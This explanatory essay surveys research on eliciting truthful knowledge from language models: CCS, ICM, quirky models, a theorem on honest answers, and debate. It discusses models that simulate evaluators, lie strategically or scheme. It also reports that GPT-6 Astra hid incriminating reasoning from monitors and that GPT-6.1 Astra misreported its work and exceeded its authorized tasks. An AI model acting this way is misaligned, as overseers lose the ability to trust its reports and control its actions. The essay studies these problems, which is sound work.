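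Across ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model's own accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS appears to have recovered what the model knew when its output was wrong, although the extra text may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate errors, since it behaved much the same when the preceding answers were correct.

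Burns and colleagues concluded from two results that truth is often salient. CCS sometimes worked with a single contrast pair, and a much cruder method based on principal component analysis (PCA) scored 70.1%, almost as well as CCS. That method takes the first principal component, which is the direction along which the two halves of the pairs differ most. Its score casts some doubt on the theory behind CCS, since PCA doesn't use logical consistency.

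### Why consistency does not single out the truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof doesn't imply that a linear probe could express every such property, or that training would find it, but it does mean that the loss can't explain why CCS finds truth when it does. Whether CCS finds truth depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

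Their experiments changed which feature the probes found most readily. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and gave the reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Unsupervised probes that had distinguished positive from negative reviews now did no better than chance. PCA and many of the CCS runs sorted the reviews by the added word. Next the researchers inserted the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

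In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the question at hand. It showed her classifying texts by topic, correctly except when the topic was a company, which she mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. PCA mostly still gave the right topic.

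In all of these experiments, a linear probe trained with correct labels worked well, so the truth was readily accessible by that measure. The unsupervised search still found something else, which shows that truth can be accessible without being salient.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that stricter consistency requirements would exclude rivals such as bananas but not Alice's opinion, because a person's beliefs are also consistent with each other. A probe that reports a simulated person's beliefs is the human simulator again, found by search rather than by training on human labels. Collin Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar's team doubt that the list would be short, because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing what many political groups, cultures and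 famous people believe. They also concede that their probes may have had nothing to do with Alice's beliefs, since when her stated opinion is "positive", a probe can succeed by checking whether that word matches the last word of the statement.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes fixing this by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately, to remove any distracting feature that its pairs share. The method hardly improved accuracy in a later test with a different distraction, a professor's stated opinion about a math problem.

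### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to meet Farquhar's objection by demanding more than logical consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a complete set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It gives a labelled dataset D the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

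The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example x_i, it takes the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the label y_i given every other labelled example. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as labelling as correct two different answers to the same math problem. The weight α starts at 50.

Suppose a model has to label four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, so logic alone permits four labelings. Mutual predictability favours the two that rate either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating as more harmless, because the model has a concept that connects the two judgments. The model assigns the first of these labelings a higher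 probability. CCS does not favour a concept over its opposite.

No computer could check every possible labelling of a thousand examples, so the method searches step by step:

1. Choose a few examples at random, typically eight, and give them random labels.
2. Choose another example, which may already have a label, and assign the label that the model considers most likely given the rest.
3. If labels now contradict each other, replace them with the consistent combination that scores highest.
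4. Keep the change if the score rises by some amount Δ. If the score falls (so that Δ is negative), keep the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T decreases as the search goes on.
5. Repeat until the examples have labels, then finetune the model on them.

Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck with its random first labels. With the paper's settings, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the start, and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps.

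The results were close to those of training on correct labels:

| Task | ICM | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school math problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human raters) | 53.0% |
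| Predicting an author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not tested |

The models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. To check that they weren't just insensitive to labeling mistakes, the researchers prompted them with labels that were as accurate as ICM's but wrong at random. The models did worse with these labels. In weak-to-strong training, random errors are the harmless kind, so ICM's labels probably did better because they follow the model's own concept of the task, even where that concept is wrong.

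The gender task was meant to test a superhuman ability. The model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. ICM reached about 80% accuracy without labels showing who wrote each post, compared with 60% for five human annotators.

The most practical experiment trained reward models for RLHF. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies using the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet and a one-sentence description of what to look for. The resulting reward model scored 0.79 on RewardBench, a standard test, which was 0.06 higher than a reward model trained on 512 human labels. A reward model trained on 5,000 human labels had a higher average score than the ICM one, largely because it did much better on two hard parts of the test, where most of the other reward models scored close to chance.

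The researchers then trained two chat assistants, one with each of the 5,000-pair reward models. The assistants performed about equally well overall, but the one trained with the unsupervised reward model was better at chat and safety and worse at math and code. One weakness is that a reward model from Anthropic's production system graded both assistants. Still, the experiment is the closest that unsupervised elicitation has come to the way companies train assistants.

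### Poems about the sun

Wen's team also designed a task on which their method should fail. They imagined a user who privately prefers poems that mention the sun, generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned it, and asked Llama to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

The model surely had the knowledge it needed, since any language model can detect the word "sun" in a poem, but nothing led it to connect the word with quality. A few labelled examples would probably have established that connection. Without labels, the search can only return the model's existing concept of "better".

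This is a mild failure, because nobody would expect a model to guess a stranger's taste. The more dangerous case for alignment is when the model readily finds a wrong interpretation of the question, because the search would then return a confident and coherent set of labels based on it. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether the model has understood an instruction as intended, perhaps with the help of scalable oversight.

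### How much of the success was due to the method

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much simpler methods do almost as well on the same datasets. On the math and chat tasks, it was enough to finetune the model on its own first guesses after removing contradictions. On the chat task, a prompt containing one example with a random label scored within a point of prompts with correct labels, presumably because the model needed little more than to see what form the answer should take.

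Two of ICM's best results also look weaker than they first appear. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule revealed which answers to a question shared the same correct label, so one obviously false answer could expose several others. On the gender task, Wen's team reported about 65% from simply asking the model, but Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% the same way, which leaves only a small gap for any method to close.

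They also had trouble reproducing ICM itself. When they ran the published code on the chat task, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. They would have needed correct labels to identify the peak and stop there.

All of this is consistent with salience as an explanation. If a random example or a round of tidying up is enough to get high scores, the truth must have been very easy to find on these datasets. But then the scores mostly reflect the datasets, and they are weak evidence of how ICM would do on a question where another concept is about as salient as truth.

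### Training on easy questions

Easy-to-hard generalization is a way to point a model at the right concept by training it only on questions easy enough for people to label reliably. Developers hope the model then applies the same concept to hard questions. Because the labels contain no errors for the model to copy, this method removes the main danger in weak-to-strong training.

Easy-to-hard training can't rule out the human simulator, however, because the simulator gives the same answers as the direct translator wherever people are right. Which of the two the model learns depends only on its own tendencies, so easy-to-hard training relies on salience as much as the unsupervised methods do.

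Researchers disagree about how well training on easy questions generalizes to hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models finetuned on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models finetuned on hard data. Its own tests, which grade a question's difficulty by how well models do on it, found only limited transfer in either direction. If people's judgments of difficulty don't match models' performance, part of the earlier optimism may have come from "hard" questions that weren't hard for the models.

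The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler instances of its planning tasks. Every method except plain supervised finetuning improved results on the harder instances, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. Presenting the same procedure in a different form hurt performance more than making it longer. This is a concern for alignment because questions beyond human judgment may differ from the training questions in kind, not only in length.

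### Three stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets make unsupervised elicitation look more effective than it is. In those datasets, truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer that the model can give. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They used the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and had the models answer without writing out any reasoning first.

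| Method | Where its score for a statement comes from | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | the model's preference for "true" over "false" | none |
| Bootstrapped prompt | the same, after examples that the model labelled itself in earlier rounds | none |
| CCS | a probe trained with the consistency and confidence loss | none |
| PCA | the direction along which contrast pairs differ most | none |
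| Easy-to-hard probe | a probe trained on a simple "larger than" dataset | easy questions |
| Combined probe | the CCS loss on hard questions plus ordinary training on easy ones | easy questions |
| Ensembles | a weighted sum of 128 or 256 probes | none, or easy questions |

The researchers used the bootstrapped prompt in place of ICM because it produces labels of similar accuracy with far less compute. For comparison, they also ran random probes, prompts with random labels, and probes and prompts with correct labels.

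The 8B model had to identify which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. One version of the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This sycophancy cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation and question marks in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a switch to the past or future tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that this ordering reflects how salient each feature is to the model. If so, the most salient feature was also the most relevant to alignment, because it was somebody's opinion.

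Another test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about leaning, every method mostly tracked leaning. When it was about factual correctness, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still tracked leaning more closely than correctness. News-site comments gave a similar result. When the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. The PolitiFact result probably reflects missing knowledge as well as low salience. An 8B model may not have learned whether many of these claims were accurate, and that would produce much the same result as low salience.

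People who look for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on. To test the effect of this imbalance, the researchers took sequences of ten commands issued by an AI agent, some of which downloaded and ran malware, and made 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples safe. They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence scores better than a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

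When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70B model. The probe's training data contained no computer commands, so the shortage of malicious ones couldn't affect it. On the 8B model, the probe reached only 0.67, although CCS could reach 0.75 there with balanced data.

CCS can be expected to struggle with one-sided data. If every training sequence is safe, the version ending in "Yes, this is suspicious" is always false. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation removes whatever those versions have in common, which now includes being false. Results on the math dataset only partly matched this expectation. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but to the researchers' surprise, they did as well as usual or better when all were incorrect.

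**Questions without an answer.** The last dataset mixed math solutions with political value judgments, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the math and middling ones to the politics. The researchers measured the share of the total variation in scores that comes from the math questions:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

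G stands for the scores on math, P for the scores on politics, and μ for their averages. If the two sets of scores look alike, the result is 50%. If the averages are equal but the math scores have four times the variance of the political ones, it is 80%. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60% on the 70B model, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on math. Different faults can lower the result. The bootstrapped prompt was overconfident about politics, whereas CCS had learned to tell which dataset a question came from, and the difference in averages lowered its result.

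Canavan's team had hoped that combining easy labels with unsupervised search, or pooling many probes, would solve these problems. Each approach helped in some cases, but neither did so reliably. The team tested no weak-to-strong methods and none that finetune the model, so their negative results don't cover the confidence loss or the full form of ICM. They also left out more elaborate consistency checks and models that scheme, and they call some of their datasets unrealistic. For unbalanced data, they suggest roughly labeling the examples first and then resampling them, but they did not try this.

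The study used two models, neither close to the current frontier. On the one task it ran on both, easy-to-hard training did much better with the larger model, so larger models might do better on the other tests too. The warning about silent failure applies at any model size, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels. There, a search that had found political leaning or a professor's opinion instead of truth would return answers that looked as orderly as true ones.

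### Whether superhuman knowledge would be salient

Nearly all of these tests cover matters that people have written about at length. A model that has read many science questions with their answers has an easier task than one that must report something nobody has written down. OpenAI's weak-to-strong researchers call this problem pretraining leakage. They expect future models to acquire much of their superhuman ability in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, and suspect that knowledge gained this way will be harder to elicit. Their result with image models is modest evidence that it can be elicited.

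Leaked answers are probably the smaller part of the problem. Wen and colleagues point out that Llama did little better than chance on their benchmarks when simply asked, that they had changed the format of the questions, and that Claude's pretraining text did not include the data for their chat assistant. The last two points are reasonable. The first is weak, because a few examples with random labels raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points on the math and misconception tasks, which suggests the format had been lowering the model's accuracy.

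Concepts that leak in from human writing are harder to rule out. People often write that solutions are right or wrong and that replies are helpful or rude, and a model that predicts this writing well will have learned those distinctions. Mutual predictability relies on the model having learned them. When the task is to judge a million lines of new code, what the model has learned from the same writing is what reviewers call safe. A flaw that no reviewer would notice has no effect on what reviewers write, so learning to predict their words gives the model no practice in looking for it. Burns and colleagues made a related point in 2022, that CCS requires a model that can evaluate whether a statement is true and does so while reading it. "What a good reviewer would conclude" is consistent and highly predictable, so a search for coherence could easily return that instead of the truth.

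Other kinds of training may have the opposite effect. If reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing programs that run correctly, regardless of what people think of them, the model benefits from representing whether a program will run correctly. It might then have a clearer concept of working code than of code that looks good to people. Llama also did much better than the annotators on the gender task without any labels, which is some reason for optimism. But the annotators were just bad at the task, and didn't share a confident, widely published false belief that the model could have found instead of the truth.

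Wen's team expect unsupervised methods to outperform human supervision once models are broadly superhuman. Shrivastava's team see no strong reason to expect this of the simple methods they tested, because some of the beliefs people hold most consistently may be wrong. Existing benchmarks can't settle this question, because on most of them the answer people believe is also the true one. A better test would use questions that most people get wrong. The pretraining text would exclude the corrections but include enough raw data for a model to work out the right answer.

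## Whether the model reports what it knows

Even if training reliably found the truth before any rival concept, the model would still have to report it. A model that answers strategically may have a clear concept of truth, answer honestly whenever its trainers can check, and lie when they can't. A human simulator has learned to say what people believe, so it isn't lying. Both give the same answers as an honest model on every question that people can check.

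### Why better labels don't settle it

Christiano and colleagues work through the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, the component that answers questions about the vault. The breaker describes a possible situation in which that training produces a reporter that gives false answers. The situation counts only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that it is wrong. One such case defeats the proposal, however improbable. The standard is this strict because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, when there is little time to develop another.

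The builder first proposes training on questions that people can answer with confidence. The breaker replies that the direct translator and the human simulator then have the same loss, so training on this data can't select one over the other. The builder could then look for labels that distinguish the two, and the report discusses three ways to get them.

One person could operate the vault and try to fool another who is watching. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a human could find. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the camera is fine. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates this observer gets it wrong, while a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

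AI assistants could extend what people know, for example through debate. Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample even if this works as well as it could. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can explain why they fold that way. The vault's AI may likewise know things that no assistant trained with a similar amount of computation could teach people. A reporter could then pass every test by imitating the best-informed humans.

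The third idea is to search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would best help them predict the camera's video. But the best picture might contain only variables that people can't connect to diamonds or robbers, so nobody could use it to label anything. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

Under the first two proposals, the bad reporter has to imitate a more capable person, but it can still get a perfect score by doing so. Christiano and colleagues conclude that labels aren't enough and that training also needs a regularizer or an inductive bias (a tendency in the training process itself) that favors the direct translator when both reporters fit the data equally well.

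Regularizers have been easy to defeat in this game. One in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers vary this way because two states can predict the same video when only one involves a fake diamond. A human simulator bases its answers only on the video, so it would normally give the same answer for both states. But it can earn the reward by varying its answers at random. If a person who saw the video would put the chance of a fake at 10%, the simulator can answer "fake" for an arbitrary tenth of the internal states, whether or not the diamond is fake in those states.

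### A theorem about honest answers

Friedl and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form in 2026. They describe the model's situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for the model's decision, its reward and facts about the environment. Arrows show which facts influence others and what the model can observe when it decides.

The main example is an AI that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, then answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to them, and the AI may be able to infer whether the sun was shining. The developers can't make the reward depend directly on sunshine because they have no instrument that records it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

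In this framework, an agent is a rule for how to behave under every possible change to the environment, such as a move to a hotter country or a jammed wind gauge. It is *robustly capable* if its behavior is always the best possible for its objective. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable.

The first result is that an evaluation that is always correct rewards honesty, even though the evaluator never sees what the agent believes. Friedl and colleagues compare this to a football referee whose calls go to an infallible video check after the match. A referee who earns a bonus for every correct call does best by making the call that seems most likely to be right, which is the honest one. Some calls will still be wrong, because the referee relies on assistants who sometimes make mistakes. If the available information settles the question and the agent is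 capable enough to use it, the honest answer is also the true one.

The second result covers evaluators who make mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Random mistakes can't be predicted, so honesty is still the best policy when a reviewer makes only those. But suppose the reviewer passes 70% of the programs that have a certain subtle flaw. A model that recognizes the flaw earns its reward 70% of the time by answering "safe" and only 30% of the time by answering "unsafe". Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent is dishonest in such a case and becomes an *evaluation simulator*, their more general version of the human simulator.

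Their impossibility theorem applies even when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It assumes only that the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside the training set, such as when code has flaws too subtle for the engineer labeling it to notice. "Say what is true" and "say what the evaluator would believe" then work equally well in every training situation. A training strategy that does not favor one robustly capable agent over another may therefore produce an agent that follows either policy.

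### What the theorem leaves open

A strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The proof assumes an indifferent strategy, so much of the conclusion is already in the premise. What the proof adds is that some evaluation simulator always does perfectly in training, as long as the evaluator is fallible somewhere outside it. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior, but the proof covers only indifferent strategies.

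The theorem is compatible with a strategy that produces an honest agent 99.9% of the time or 0.1% of the time. It wouldn't apply if developers had good reason to believe that training never settles on an evaluation simulator, because their strategy then wouldn't be indifferent. But the theorem shows that correct feedback alone can't provide that assurance.

The result about learnable mistakes is also limited, because it applies only to agents that are optimal for their training objective. Real training usually stops while the model could still improve on that objective. In the weak-to-strong experiments, for example, students outperformed their teachers because they fitted the teachers' labels imperfectly.

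Other simplifications make the problem look easier than it is. The framework assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. The first two results also assume that the agent's answers affect only its reward, but the answers of a system that runs a vault affect what people do next.

Whether training on easy questions produces the direct translator or the human simulator remains an empirical question about inductive bias. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that it would produce the translator, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. Neural networks' tendency to learn simpler functions first also helps if the translator is the simpler of the two, but the human simulator may be simpler. Translation gets harder as the model's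 concepts move away from human ones, and a model trained on human writing already has much of what it needs to predict people.

Developers could also base the feedback on more than behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to read the model's beliefs, so that training could reward answers that match them. This works only if developers can still read the belief when the answer is false.

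### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether knowledge remains readable in this situation. They finetuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" did. Each of Bob's mistakes follows a rule that someone might plausibly confuse with the right one:

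| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the first digit is one too high |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes, if it lies east of Greenwich |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's largest city |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Contradict, if the second contains a word like "not" or "never" |

This produced 96 quirky models, one for each pairing of eight base models (of up to 12 billion parameters) with 12 datasets. The researchers then trained probes on the activations for Alice's questions and applied them to the activations for Bob's.

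The setup has the same ambiguity as the vault. In Alice's prompts, the true answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. The two differ only in Bob's prompts. The best probes tracked the true answer, recovering 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

In the harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that had learned Bob's labels scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. The share recovered was higher for more capable base models.

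The result depended on which layer the researchers probed. Probes on the middle layers tended to match the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. This choice requires only Alice's questions, so a developer could make it without knowing when the model gives false answers.

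Unsupervised probes did worse. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on everything, including Bob's hard questions. One advantage of the unsupervised probes was that they rarely switched to following the model's output. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the probes are valuable because of this bias, not because they need no labels.

The researchers also built a detector that learns the normal pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then flags any question where the pattern is unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector doesn't try to recover the right answer, but developers could use its warnings to decide which answers not to trust.

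These experiments are the best evidence here that a model can keep a readable record of the truth while saying something else. They are also a favorable case, for three reasons:

- Half of the finetuning taught the models to give correct answers on the same subjects, which probably made the truth easier to find than it would be in a model rewarded only for pleasing people.
- Bob's rules are simple shortcuts, whereas a human simulator needs a detailed account of what people believe. That account would also be a stronger rival for a probe to pick up.
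- The quirky models have no goal that their false answers serve, and nothing in their training rewarded them for hiding what they know. Mallen and colleagues themselves distinguish such models from ones that deceive strategically.

Most of the experiments used a light form of finetuning that changes relatively few numbers in the model. Finetuning whole models instead reduced the average share of the gap recovered on the harder test from 56% to 53%. The drop is small, but a few thousand examples of Bob's mistakes are very little training compared with what a commercial model goes through.

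### Telling the model who is judging

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that a model may learn to satisfy its evaluator and try to use that tendency. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator and its faults. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any the model has encountered and hope the model gives answers that would satisfy it. In the vault example, the training prompts might describe a judge who sees only the video, and the final prompt might describe a judge who knows everything that happened in the room.

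In one of their two experiments, the researchers finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on politically slanted answers, written from four positions ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One version of the model was trained with the correct label for each position, another with shuffled labels, and a third with no labels. At test time the researchers asked for an "unbiased" answer, using a label that had never appeared in training, and another AI model graded whether the replies treated both sides evenly.

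| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Before any of this training | 82.0% |

The correct labels undid just under half of the damage ((64.8 − 49.8) / (82.0 − 49.8) ≈ 0.47). The original model was still much more even-handed, so the method limited the harm from bad training data but did not get the model to do anything it couldn't already do. Harris and colleagues caution that the grader belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the training answers, so the grader may have favored some replies.

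The other experiment was about flattery. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and the reward depended on how suggestible the evaluator was, a number *s*:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 1, or *s* if that is higher | 0 |
| User is wrong | *s* | 1 |

Agreeing with a wrong answer earns more than correcting it when *s* is 1.3, but less when *s* is 0.6. The values of *s* used in training ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If they were spread evenly, a model without information about *s* would earn 1 on average whether it agreed with a wrong answer or corrected it, so training would not encourage it to start correcting people.

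After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all. False agreement fell to 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for the model trained without labels, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over nine training runs that Harris and colleagues did with different random seeds. In three of the runs, the model never stopped flattering the user.

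The approach is promising where developers know what is wrong with their evaluators. But in the lower half of the training range, correcting the user already earned more reward than agreeing, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. Nobody can supply a training example from a judge who sees flaws that all people miss. A model told to answer for such a judge might report the truth, or it might report what people imagine a perfect judge would say. The training data fit both, so the original problem remains. The method also teaches the model to adjust its answers to whoever is judging, which is worrying in a model that might have reasons to mislead a weak judge.

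### The leap of faith

Jan Leike helped to develop the weak-to-strong approach but is wary of relying on generalization alone, which he describes in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* as a "leap of faith on generalization". Developers can collect evidence about how a method works in other settings and check a few answers at great expense, but eventually they have to trust answers they can't verify. Leike expects a superhuman model to understand when they have reached that point, and that would be a natural moment for it to turn against them.

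Scheming is a more serious problem than an unfavorable inductive bias. Developers can study inductive bias on questions whose answers they know and hope that the findings carry over to the rest. But if the model can tell which questions those are, good results on them are no evidence about the rest, because a scheming model would produce the same results. Making the truth more salient wouldn't help either.

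Newer models seem increasingly able to notice such differences. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can manipulate its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) to hide incriminating information. It seems more likely to do this when it suspects someone is watching. Transformer also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model could solve, without writing out any reasoning, math problems that take a human expert about half an hour. OpenAI confirms that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, but notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to do so. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

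Leike would prefer to avoid the leap. Developers could train a model with methods they trust more and use weak-to-strong generalization only as an independent check on the result, or to get more out of a small number of good labels. He also proposes running many consistency checks on a model's claims at once. For instance, its answers should agree when the same question is worded differently, and its answer to a large question should fit its answers to the parts. A model that passes all the checks is either truthful or lying with extraordinary consistency, and each added check raises the ability a model needs to lie without failing one.

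These checks provide safety only up to some level of capability. Leike accepts this limit because he aims to stay ahead of the best current models. The checks are weaker against human simulators. Because people's beliefs are fairly consistent too, a human simulator could pass many of the checks without any special skill at lying.

### Base models and trained agents

Burns and colleagues respond to the worry about strategic models by proposing to start elicitation with a pretrained base model, which they assume will be highly intelligent but not highly agentic. It would have no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive anyone. They would then use the knowledge elicited from it to build an aligned model, which may well be an agent. They list their assumption about the base model among several that researchers should validate, work towards making true, or prepare to do without.

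The assumption is reasonable for a model that has only learned to predict text. Released models have also had extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such a model may not report honestly even on its own work. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

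Asking a model what it has just done is an unusually easy case for elicitation, because the model has the relevant information in front of it and testers can compare its report with what happened. If training doesn't secure an honest answer there, it is hard to be confident about questions that nobody can check. Still, the published accounts don't establish that the model was lying, since an inaccurate report can also come from confusion over a long task. Telling the two apart would require a separate measurement of what the model believed, perhaps with a probe that works as a lie detector.

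Deception of this sort doesn't require long-term goals either. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* mentions that the model had become better at persisting until a task was finished, and that OpenAI finds it difficult to balance this persistence against staying within permitted limits. A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks could learn to overstate its success simply because that earned a better score. This would be closer to the learnable mistakes in Friedl's theorem than to scheming, and better evaluation might correct it. OpenAI has not yet identified the cause.

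OpenAI still seems to trust the base model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, with reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behavior. That fits the view that the deceptive behavior arises after pretraining, but doesn't prove it. More feedback on behavior can teach a model to be honest where testers can check, but it doesn't ensure honesty elsewhere.

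Developers could try to keep Burns's assumption true by applying elicitation to the base model, before any reinforcement learning. Most elicitation experiments have used base models. But if future models acquire much of their superhuman knowledge through reinforcement learning, the base model won't have what developers most need to elicit. The model that does have it will have spent much of its training learning which answers earn a reward.

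## Why an honest debater should win, and when the argument fails

A model that has learned which answers are rewarded will reliably tell the truth only where true answers are rewarded more than convincing false ones. Human raters can't ensure this for questions they are unable to judge. Debate helps them by adding a second model, which knows about as much as its opponent and wins by exposing the opponent's errors.

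### The game

In the game Irving and colleagues propose, the two debaters first answer the same question, and they may give the same answer. They then take turns making statements, up to a fixed number, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most useful true information. Developers run these debates during training. Afterwards the model can answer without debating, because training has already rewarded the answers that hold up in a debate.

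For example, a traveller acting as judge might ask two debaters where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might feel sure of the answer after any of these statements and still be missing something. The debate ends when one debater has nothing left to say that could change the traveller's mind.

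Alice and Bob's debate about Alaska and Bali follows a single line of argument instead of listing every argument for each place. The rules keep it short because a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, and a debater that switches to a new answer loses. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on a vast number of possible continuations, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about which move is best, and a beginner can count the score at the end.

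The hope that an honest debater will win rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false answer has a weak point, and an opponent that finds it can steer the debate to it. If the claim holds, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood, as a lawyer with a guilty client might.

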